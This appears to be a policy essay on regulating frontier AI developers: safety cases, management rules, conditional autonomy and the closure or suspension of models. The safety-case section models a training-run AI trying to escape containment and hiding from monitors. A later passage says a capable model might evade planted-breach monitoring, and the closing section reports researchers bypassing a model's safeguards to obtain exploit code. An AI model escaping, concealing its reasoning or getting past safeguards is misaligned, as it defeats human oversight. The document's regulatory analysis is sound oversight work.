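An AI regulator should keep checking whether its management ratings predict how safely developers operate. The ratings would be measuring something other than safety if highly rated developers took as long to fix serious flaws as low-rated ones and had as many breaches in surprise tests.

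### Safety cases

A safety case requires the developer to explain why its system is safe enough, whereas in the approaches above the regulator chooses what to look at. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and describes it as a structured, defensible argument about a system in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

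A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A developer might argue that a training run is unlikely to harm outsiders because:

- the model will try to break out in at most 10% of such runs;
- an attempt will succeed at most 1% of the time;
- monitoring will miss at most 10% of successful escapes.

If the estimates can be multiplied, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitoring missed 80% of actual escapes, the chance would be one in 1,250, eight times higher. Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer find the assumption that matters most, which a list of passed tests would not.

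In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The documentation would cover the same three layers as the example: training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it.

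The proposal also includes several internal checks, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI is already implementing these guidelines internally.

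One safeguard would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. This would help with ignored alerts but not with misjudged ones, such as the alert of 27 June before the Hugging Face break-in. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal or external use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

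Mowshowitz thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that it does not rest with one level of management. All of OpenAI's reviewers work for a company that loses money when a run stops, so outside reviewers would be even more valuable.

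Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI provides some outside review. According to Mowshowitz, it covers four claims: that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. For example, if a model could hide its reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts would be weak evidence that it had made none.

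A weak safety case can be worse than none if it gives people false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, completed the year before. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated their task as documenting its safety.

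A regulator could ask developers to state in advance what would prove each of their claims wrong. A developer that claimed its model could not reach the internet would then have to stop if a tester found a way for it to do so, instead of rewriting the claim to exclude the tester's method. Officials could also compare the predictions in old safety cases with later events. If developers estimated that escapes would happen once in 10,000 runs, but they kept happening every few hundred, the developers' estimates would deserve little trust.

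### Do management rules reward paperwork?

The best argument for management rules is that developers know far more about their systems than officials do. An official who wrote a test environment into law would probably choose a worse one than a good engineer would, and it would soon be out of date. Coglianese and Lazer add that employees are more likely to follow rules their own organisation wrote. Requiring companies to plan can also uncover problems they would not otherwise have paid to look for, including some that are cheap to fix.

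Critics say they teach companies to produce good documents instead of safe products. Nimrod is a clear example. Officials can easily check that a plan has a chapter on cyberattacks, but finding out whether the engineers follow the plan takes time and skill. Under the multitask model, a regulator that grades only the documents will get better documents, possibly at the expense of the engineering.

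Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge this problem and argue that the success of management rules depends on whether the regulator can get firms to take social goals seriously when they plan, and then to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Nash's later *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that such strategies can help but are too unreliable to be society's main form of protection.

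Environmental regulators can often measure pollution directly, which gives them alternatives to management rules. An AI regulator has fewer alternatives, so it will probably have to rely on management rules more than Coglianese and Nash would recommend. It can limit the drawbacks by spending less time reading plans and more time testing whether they work, with planted breaches, unannounced drills and private conversations with engineers.

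The oversight body can also require a few specific technologies where the right precaution is already clear. For example, it can require developers to keep unalterable records of their agents' activity. These records are useful whatever model a company trains, and an inspector can check for them in an afternoon. Such a rule leaves developers little room to evade it through clever drafting, and it preserves the evidence investigators would need if a developer's own plan proved wrong.

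## Autonomy that depends on performance

Under conditional autonomy, a regulator gives a developer more freedom when there is evidence that it manages its risks well, and takes that freedom away if it performs badly. Watching every developer equally closely would waste inspectors' time on the careful ones and give no developer a reason to do better than the minimum.

The regulator has to settle three things in advance:

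- what it grants, such as permission to start training runs without prior approval;
- what evidence earns the grant, such as a year of prompt repairs and a good score at finding planted breaches;
- what takes the grant away, such as failure to report a serious incident.

Several other arrangements also give firms more freedom, but on different terms:

| Arrangement | What the firm gains | What happens if it behaves badly |
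|---|---|---|
| Deregulation | Freedom from a rule, along with every other firm | Nothing, unless the law changes again |
| Delegation | The right to do part of the regulator's job | The regulator can take the job back |
| Legal safe harbour | Protection from some lawsuits or penalties if it follows set steps | A court may deny the protection, but only after the harm |
| Voluntary self-regulation | Freedom to write its own rules | The firm decides, as under the White House accord |
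| Conditional autonomy | Freedom from close oversight | Close oversight returns |

An arrangement can combine delegation with autonomy that depends on performance. The US aviation regulator delegates certification of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing itself, but it has withdrawn that right and later restored it in response to Boeing's performance.

### The charter-school bargain

American charter schools are a simple example of conditional autonomy. They receive public money but are exempt from many of the rules for ordinary public schools. In return, each school works under a fixed-term contract, typically five years in California, and must pass a review to get another. In *Structuring Charter School Accountability*, Smith, Zimmer and Kho (2026) count more than 8,100 charter schools nationwide, with over 3.7 million pupils. A public body called an authorizer, usually the local school district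 in California, approves, monitors and renews each school's charter.

A 2019 California law made the length of a charter school's next contract depend on its performance. A high-performing school can get up to seven years, a middling one five, and a low-performing one no more than two. Of the 1,159 schools with ratings in 2025, 185 were high-performing, 917 middling and 57 low-performing. Good schools therefore get fewer reviews, and authorizers can spend more time on weak ones. An AI regulator could also give better-performing developers longer terms, measured in months instead of years.

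The bargain works less well between reviews. According to Smith and colleagues, California law gives authorizers no clear power to order specific corrections during a contract, so they can often do little short of revoking the charter. Brandon Wright, Bruno Manno and Chester Finn, who support charter schools, made a similar complaint about the United States as a whole in the education magazine Kappan in 2017. They asked what an authorizer should do with a school that is strong in some subjects and weak in others when the only choices are to renew the charter or close the school.

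Authorizers rarely close charter schools for poor academic performance, which accounted for 14% of charter closures nationally between 2022 and 2024. Low enrolment accounted for 47%, and fraud or mismanagement for 22%. The 14% may understate the role of poor performance, because parents may have left some bad schools before an authorizer acted.

California's charter school pupils do about as well in mathematics as similar pupils in ordinary public schools, and slightly better in reading. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the schools' freedom, the threat of non-renewal or something else caused the difference.

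### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator whose only serious sanction is closure will tolerate a lot of misconduct before using it. In *The Benign Big Gun*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that regulators get the most cooperation when they have many sanctions, from mild to very severe, and start with the mildest. They picture these as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because the regulator uses it most often, and the harshest sanction at the narrow top. For an AI developer, the steps might be a private conversation, a written warning, monthly instead of quarterly inspections, mandatory approval for each training run, and finally suspension.

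The regulator moves up a step when the firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm starts to comply. The severe sanctions at the top make the mild ones at the bottom more effective, because the firm knows what will follow if it ignores them.

This approach is meant to work on firms with different motives. A firm that cares only about profit will exploit a regulator that never punishes anyone. But constant punishment annoys managers who were trying to do the right thing, and they may stop cooperating. Braithwaite had interviewed managers in several industries and watched inspectors at work in nursing homes. He found that even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, managers of profit-making homes often agreed to expensive improvements because the law required it or because the inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit.

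The economic argument comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. Suppose a firm gets 3 in each round while it and the regulator cooperate, 4 in a round when it cheats a trusting regulator, and 2 in each round when they are hostile to each other. Cheating gains the firm 1 now and costs it 1 in every later round of hostility. If the firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cooperation is better when

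3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½.

The firm therefore has to value the next round at least half as much as this one. Most factory owners expect to deal with the same inspector for decades and would easily meet this condition. A developer that believes its next model will win the race might not, because it would care little about how the regulator treats it afterward. This makes conditional autonomy least effective when competition is most intense.

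*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. This model gives officials a lot of discretion, since they decide when persuasion has failed. In *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt the regulator unless third parties are involved in the process. In AI, those third parties could include independent evaluators and the developers' own employees.

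### Harrington's two groups

Economists noticed that many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which the regulator sorts firms by their record into a trusted group, which it rarely inspects, and a watched group, which it inspects often.

Suppose that:

- complying with a rule costs a firm 10 in each period;
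- the regulator inspects a trusted firm with probability 0.1, and moves it to the watched group without a fine if it is breaking the rule;
- the regulator inspects a watched firm with probability 0.4, fines it 20 if it is breaking the rule, and returns it to the trusted group if it is complying;
- the firm counts a cost in the next period as 0.95 of the same cost now.

A watched firm that breaks the rule faces an expected fine of 0.4 × 20 = 8. That is less than the cost of complying, so a firm that considered only the current period would break the rule in both groups.

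But a firm that looks ahead will also want to return to the trusted group. Suppose it complies only while watched. Let *T* be its expected total cost, counting all future periods, when it starts in the trusted group, and *W* the same cost when it starts in the watched group. Then:

- *T* = 0.95 × (0.9*T* + 0.1*W*)
- *W* = 10 + 0.95 × (0.6*W* + 0.4*T*)

The first equation gives *T* ≈ 0.655*W*. Substituting that into the second gives *W* ≈ 55 and *T* ≈ 36. The same method gives the costs of the firm's other options:

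| Firm's policy | Total cost, starting trusted | Total cost, starting watched |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 200 | 200 |
| Never comply | 105 | 160 |
| Comply only while watched | 36 | 55 |

The firm's cheapest strategy by far is to comply only while watched. In the watched group, compliance costs the firm 2 more than the expected fine but gives it a 40% chance of returning to the group where it can break the rule almost for free. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage. With these inspection rates and fines, a watched firm would comply even if compliance cost almost 29 per period, more than three times the expected fine.

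On average, the firm stays in the trusted group for 1/0.1 = 10 periods and in the watched group for 1/0.4 = 2.5 periods, so it complies for 2.5 periods out of every 12.5, or 20% of the time. The average inspection rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate and kept the fine at 20, the expected fine would be only 3.2 and no firm would comply. Uniform inspection would make firms comply only if the rate were at least 50%.

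The regulator can increase compliance, up to a point, by making trust harder to regain. If a watched firm that passes an inspection has a one in four chance of returning to the trusted group, it spends half its time in the watched group and complies while there. If the chance is one in twenty, the firm stops complying and pays the fines, because it is unlikely to return soon enough to make compliance worthwhile.

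None of these changes makes the firm comply while it is trusted, because a firm that gets caught only has to bear, for a while, the compliance costs it would have borne all along if it had been honest. To make a trusted firm comply, the regulator would have to fine it at least 100 when it was caught, or make watched status cost it about 45 per period on top of compliance.

This second option may be more realistic for AI than for factories. If a watched developer had to wait for approval before each training run, a few weeks' delay could cost it far more than it had saved by skipping a safeguard. But the developer would then fight hard to keep its trusted status, and officials might hesitate to take it away.

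### Evidence that changing scrutiny works

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's model on 114 students who played for money. The students chose whether to comply or violate, and a computer moved them between two inspection groups, one trusted and one watched. In one version, compliance cost 200, and the expected fine for a violation was 10 in the trusted group and 150 in the watched group. The model predicted that nobody would comply while trusted and everyone would comply while watched. The students actually complied in 11% of their choices in the trusted group and 63% in the watched group.

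The students responded to the rules in line with the model, but much less sharply. A regulator could therefore expect the watched group to improve, but not assume that everyone in it had become safe.

Cason and Gangadharan also describe a version of the model with a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. The threat of permanent scrutiny greatly reduces violations, but only if inspectors never make mistakes. If they occasionally accuse an innocent firm, every firm will eventually end up in the third group. AI evaluations are fallible, so a developer should always have some way to regain trust.

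American air pollution enforcement provides stronger evidence because it concerns real companies. The Environmental Protection Agency puts repeat offenders in a high-priority category and fines them more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency stopped escalating but kept total fines constant. To keep damage constant without escalation, it would have to raise fines by 519%. These figures come from a model of how plants decide to invest, fitted to data, so they depend on the model being right.

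*Regulatory Dealing* suggests that firms may also comply because the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. In AI, this would be dangerous if the regulator ignored weak containment because a developer published good reports. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) keeps the two groups from Harrington's scheme but moves firms into the watched group at random, which takes fewer inspections. Because a good record doesn't keep a firm out of the watched group, this version is less useful for rewarding good conduct.

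### Harm that can't be undone

In Harrington's model, the regulator learns that a trusted firm is breaking the rule only by catching it. This is tolerable when each violation does minor, repairable damage, but much less so when a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose each period of violation carries a 1% chance of irreversible harm, and compliance carries none. A trusted firm that breaks the rule then has about a 9% chance of causing the harm by the end of the period in which an inspector catches it. Over 100 periods, a firm that never complied would have a 63% chance of causing it. Under Harrington's scheme, the chance would still be about 55%, because the firm would break the rule 80% of the time.

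A regulator should grant developers autonomy over decisions whose bad effects it can notice and reverse. A trusted developer could choose the format of its reports, schedule routine tests or decide how to fix minor flaws. The developer should still have to show that its containment works before it trains a model that might try to escape. A good record could make that check quicker, but should not remove it.

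### How American nuclear plants earn less inspection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a system of conditional oversight since 2000. It rates each significant problem at a plant by colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. Some ratings come from inspections and others from figures that plants report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

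A chart called the action matrix turns the colours into a level of oversight. The table simplifies the version in the NRC's staff manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Standard inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | Adds an inspection of the causes and repairs |
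| 3 | One Yellow result | Makes a deeper inspection and checks how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Examines the whole plant, including its safety culture, and may order a shutdown |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Orders a shutdown |

The NRC expects a plant in column 1 to deal with its minor problems itself, but it still inspects the plant regularly and keeps some inspectors permanently on site. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the standard programme involves thousands of hours of inspection at each reactor. The NRC's trusted group therefore gets far more attention than Harrington's.

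The rules also make it hard for a plant to regain trust by waiting. A problem counts against the plant until the plant passes the follow-up inspection. If a poor quarterly figure returns to Green before then, the NRC keeps open a substitute finding of the original colour. A rating stays in force while the plant appeals against it.

Leaving column 4 takes longer still. The plant has to carry out a list of agreed improvements, and the NRC has to verify them. According to the NRC's manual, real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters. Even after the plant leaves, the NRC can give it extra attention for up to two years.

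In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five in the second. This could mean that the industry is very safe, that the categories are too coarse to show important differences, or both. An AI regulator that gave nearly every developer its highest rating would have the same difficulty interpreting the ratings.

### What the NRC changed in 2026

In January, the commissioners decided that White findings would no longer count in the matrix if the plant identified them itself, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They also stopped several White results from adding up to a column 3 rating, so a plant with three separate White problems can now stay in column 2, however many inspections it needs.

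The first change gives plants a reason to look for problems. This would be useful in AI, where a developer that searches harder can appear less safe. But *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that where deterrence is weak, reducing penalties for companies that report themselves can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. The NRC limits this danger by excusing only low-significance findings and still sending inspectors to check the repair. An AI regulator could similarly excuse a developer that reports its own late review of alarms, but not one that conceals a break-in.

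In March the NRC made a much larger change. Together with efficiencies from 2025 and proposals for security inspections, it reduced standard inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cited improved industry performance, better technology, a 2024 law and a presidential order. The order required it to revise the system to "reduce unnecessary burdens", according to a 2025 NRC staff paper.

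The reduction is based on the industry's overall record, so a weaker plant gets the same cut in standard inspections as the best one. This makes it closer to deregulation than to conditional autonomy. It could also skew the evidence for future decisions. If inspectors found problems in proportion to their hours, they would now find about 6 problems at a plant where they used to find 10, even if nothing had improved.

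Two of the changes affect checks on the plants' own work. The NRC now sends a smaller team, once every three years, to inspect how well plants find and correct their problems. Plants will also take over their own security drills by 2028, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). These checks are risky to weaken because the case for leaving column 1 plants alone depends on their ability to find and fix problems. But the commissioners told staff to support any reductions with data and make sure inspectors could still detect a decline early.

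### Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers issue these certificates on its behalf. At Boeing, a separate unit does this work.

The FAA took this authority away for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA then capped production at 38 of the jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). The cap let the FAA act against poor production without closing the factory.

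The FAA loosened its restrictions on Boeing in stages. On 29 September 2025, it let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The next month, the FAA allowed Boeing to build more 737 MAX jets but said its oversight of production would not change, according to Fortune (2025).

In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that production quality over the previous eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. On 20 July it returned full authority for both models to Boeing, about seven years after withdrawing it for the 737 MAX and four years after withdrawing it for the 787. FAA inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they may catch faults before the aircraft is finished.

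Alternating weeks made for a good test because the same factory was building the same kinds of aircraft in both sets of weeks, so a difference in results would probably have come from who did the checking. The FAA also didn't have to wait for accidents, which are far too rare to compare. But Boeing knew when it was being tested and had a strong reason to be careful, so the results are better evidence that it can certify aircraft properly than that it will keep doing so once the comparison ends.

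The test also covered only one kind of decision. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches an approved design. The two crashes involved flight-control software that was part of the 737 MAX's design, and eight months of good production would not have revealed a flaw in that design. A regulator should therefore grant only the freedom that its evidence supports.

### A clean record and a far more capable model

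Suppose a developer has gone two years without a serious incident. It has reported honestly, fixed flaws quickly and found 15 of the 16 breaches that examiners planted in its records. It then trains its first model that can break into well-defended networks. How much of its autonomy should the developer keep?

Its record contains evidence about both the company and its models. The new model probably hasn't changed whether managers tell the truth or whether engineers respond promptly to warnings. But the fact that earlier models never broke into a network is no evidence about this one, because they were unable to. The regulator could therefore decide separately on each freedom:

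| Freedom the developer has earned | Evidence for it | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly instead of monthly reports | Two years of honest reporting | Keep |
| Setting its own deadlines for repairs | Quick repairs of earlier flaws | Keep, but check the first few repairs |
| Relying on its own monitoring | Finding 15 of 16 planted breaches | Suspend until it passes a harder version of the test |
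| Giving agents internet access without approval | No break-ins by earlier models | Withdraw until there is evidence about the new model |

The monitoring result is harder to classify because it depends on both the staff and the models. The planted breaches imitated what earlier models might do. A more capable model might hide its actions better, so examiners would have to plant subtler breaches before the regulator could rely on the monitoring again.

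This would slow developers down, and they will object that it punishes them for making progress, but the regulator would not be accusing them of anything. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer needs a new type certificate for a new design, however well it has built the old one. The NRC also has separate procedures for bringing a newly built reactor into its ordinary system of oversight.

The regulator also needs to decide how different a model must be before it counts as new. Suppose a developer loses some autonomy whenever a model scores at least 10% higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous abilities. It could release ten models in a row, each scoring 9% higher than the last, and never lose any autonomy, even though the tenth would score about 2.4 times as high as the original model. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one it fully examined.

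Time is a harder problem because the FAA compared certificates for eight months, while a frontier model may be a developer's best for only two. If the regulator waited eight months before trusting a model, the developer would usually have released a better one. Developers might therefore never earn much autonomy over their newest models, although they could earn it over older ones still in use.

The regulator could shorten the wait by testing the developer's judgement across several models, using the same idea as Boeing's alternating weeks. Suppose a developer has to make 40 decisions about whether to give agents new tools. The regulator chooses 20 at random for outside examiners to make and leaves the rest to the developer. If the examiners approve 12 of their 20 and the developer approves 19 of its own, the developer is probably too lenient. If both approve about 12, the developer has a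 good case for more freedom in similar decisions. For the most dangerous tools, examiners should check all 40 decisions before any takes effect, and compare their conclusions with the developer's afterwards.

### AI rules that already reward good conduct

Few AI rules make oversight lighter for developers that behave well. The EU gives lighter treatment to companies that sign the Code of Practice, but that treatment would depend on performance only if the AI Office withdrew it from signatories that broke their commitments. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

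The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under official supervision, come closer to making autonomy depend on performance. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act. The authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. Texas also has a sandbox, where companies that file quarterly reports can test AI systems for up to 36 months without meeting some state requirements. Both schemes are mainly for testing particular products, and neither gives a frontier developer more freedom because of its safety record.

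The lawsuit defence in the 2025 version of California's SB 813 was a safe harbour. Wills's plan for supervision comes closer to conditional autonomy because it rewards openness. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give equally large developers the same duties regardless of their records. China's lighter local registration depends on whether the underlying model has already been approved, not on the company's own conduct.

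The AI Office could build on its treatment of signatories without a new law. It already decides how often to ask each developer for information, so it could publish the conditions for fewer requests, such as prompt incident reports and good results when outsiders repeat a developer's tests. It could also say in advance which failures would bring back closer scrutiny and which new capabilities would require a developer to earn the Office's trust again.

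## Suspending models and closing developers

A regulator can supervise a careless developer more closely, but the developer still decides what to run. Closure takes that decision away, and it can apply to a single use of a model or to a whole company.

| Form of closure | What stops | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one use or group of users | For example, agents' access to the internet | Damage already done; users can switch to a less restricted model |
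| Suspension of a model | All use by customers, for a time | Disruption to businesses that rely on the model |
| Withdrawal of a model | All use by customers, permanently | Copies of the weights that other people already hold |
| Halt to training or internal use | The developer's own work on a model | What its engineers have already learned |
| End of the company | Everything it does | Staff take their knowledge to rivals, and someone may buy the models |

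Withdrawing a model works only if nobody else has a copy. Tech Policy Press notes that many advanced models run as remote services, so the technology stays in one place while people all over the world use it. A developer can switch off a model like that. But if the developer has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, the copies will keep working after the developer withdraws the model.

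The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would close some ways around an order to stop a model. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless it makes an exception. It would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and joins them in the forbidden work. It would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who runs a downloaded copy on their own.

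Deleting the weights would be more final, but it would destroy evidence. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would instead make a company under a shutdown order preserve the weights and the records of the model's operation. The stopped model would still be worth stealing, so someone would have to keep guarding it. That is harder after a company has closed, because the engineers who know how to secure its models will have left.

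### When a threat to close is believable

Suppose a developer's carelessness creates an expected harm of 2. Closing the developer would prevent that harm but cause a loss of 5, mainly in services that customers rely on. Closure would leave society 3 worse off, so even a brave and honest regulator would probably hold back. The developer can work this out too, so the threat of closure will not make it more careful.

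Now suppose a suspension costs 1 and gives the developer time to fix the fault. If it prevents the whole harm of 2, society is 1 better off, and it is still worthwhile if it prevents just over half. The developer therefore has much more reason to believe a threat of suspension than a threat of closure, even though suspension is milder.

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a sanction that it has grounds to use. It can be right in a single case but harmful over many, because other developers see what the regulator does. Suppose closing one developer would, by itself, leave society worse off by 3 units, but would also persuade each of its four rivals to take precautions worth 1 unit. Society would then be better off by 1 unit overall. A regulator that oversaw only one developer would have no others to influence, so a common regulator has more reason to carry out its threats.

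The loss from closing a developer also depends on whether its customers can switch to other developers. If the whole loss of 5 comes from lost services, and other developers can replace a share *s* of them, closing causes a loss of 5(1 − *s*). This is less than the harm of 2 when *s* is above 60%. If other developers can replace 80%, the loss is 1.

Substitutes help less if they have the same fault. The table assumes that 80% of the closed developer's work moves to rivals.

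| Rivals' risk for the same work | Harm prevented | Cost of closing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the closed developer's | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The same as the closed developer's | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |

A regulator should therefore test the rivals' models for the fault before it closes anyone.

A developer's rivals stand to gain if it closes. If five developers have equal shares of the market and one closes, each of the others grows from 20% to 25%, a quarter more business. If there are only two, the other doubles in size. Rivals have the skill to find faults in one another's models, so their reports are valuable, but they also have a reason to exaggerate. A regulator can guard against this by having someone else reproduce the finding and then running the same test on the accuser's own model.

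### Closures in auditing, banking and schools

Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited most large American companies. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left quickly, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were wrong, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

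Arthur Andersen's closure also made it harder to close another large audit firm. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office reported that the four remaining firms audited over 78% of American public companies, or 99% by sales. Two years later one of the four, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million and an outside monitor instead of seeking a conviction. A conviction could have left three firms to audit nearly every big company. There are only about five leading AI developers, so closing one would similarly weaken the threat of closing the others.

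It is also unclear how much the audits improved. In *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (2007), Jennifer Blouin, Barbara Grein and Brian Rountree studied 407 former Andersen clients, some of which had followed their old audit team to a new firm. They found no significant improvement in the accounts of clients that broke with the old team. They measured quality by how far reported profits depended on managers' estimates, a measure that would miss other kinds of improvement. Still, closing a firm for misconduct does not guarantee that its former customers will get better work elsewhere.

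Banking law is meant to prevent forbearance by giving officials less choice. In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover, and the delay added tens of billions of dollars to the eventual cost. A 1991 law therefore introduced prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and places tighter restrictions on them as it falls. Once a bank's tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets, officials normally have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or take control of it.

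A rule like this is more believable than a promise to be tough, but it needs a trigger that responds early enough. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which had cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Capital often fell only after a bank was in serious trouble, and officials who had noticed problems earlier did not always act on them. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top capital category when it failed in March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. A law that automatically suspended a developer after three serious incidents would act just as late, and it would give the developer a strong reason to avoid finding a third incident.

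Bank regulators have done better at limiting the disruption from closures. They often shut a bank on a Friday and reopen its branches on Monday under another bank's name, so the owners lose their money while depositors hardly notice. An AI regulator could arrange in advance for customers to move to an older model or another company. The AI Kill Switch Act lists moving customers among the measures officials would consider when writing shutdown rules. If this arrangement cut the cost of closing a developer from 5 to below 2, the developer would have to take the threat of closure seriously.

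Schools offer the best evidence on what happens to customers when a provider closes. Ohio passed a law that automatically closed charter schools with persistently poor results. Deven Carlson and Stéphane Lavertu found in *Charter School Closure and Student Achievement* (2016) that pupils from the closed schools eventually gained 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in reading and mathematics, which is a large effect in education.

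Pupils elsewhere fared worse. *Lights Off*, a 2017 report by the CREDO research centre at Stanford, examined 1,522 low-performing schools, charter and ordinary, that closed in 26 states. Just under half of the displaced pupils moved to a better school. Those who did made more progress than similar pupils whose low-performing schools stayed open, and the rest tended to make less. The customers of a closed AI developer would likewise be safer only if they moved to a safer model.

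### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but it also develops its own models.

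The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, wherever they were. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A more targeted stop would have required Anthropic to build such a check beforehand.

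**Legal basis.** Commerce used export controls, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known use of its kind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that officials can tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something. The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the order applied to all foreign nationals and did not name any such use.

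It is also doubtful that answering a question counts as exporting a model. Giving source code to a foreigner can be an export even inside the United States, but Fable's users never see its code or weights. The government could reply that a rival could train a similar model on enough of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. But the export regulations exempt finished software from the source code rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from it. At least one lawsuit, filed on 23 June, challenges the order.

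Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order did not explain the security concern and that officials gave the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code.

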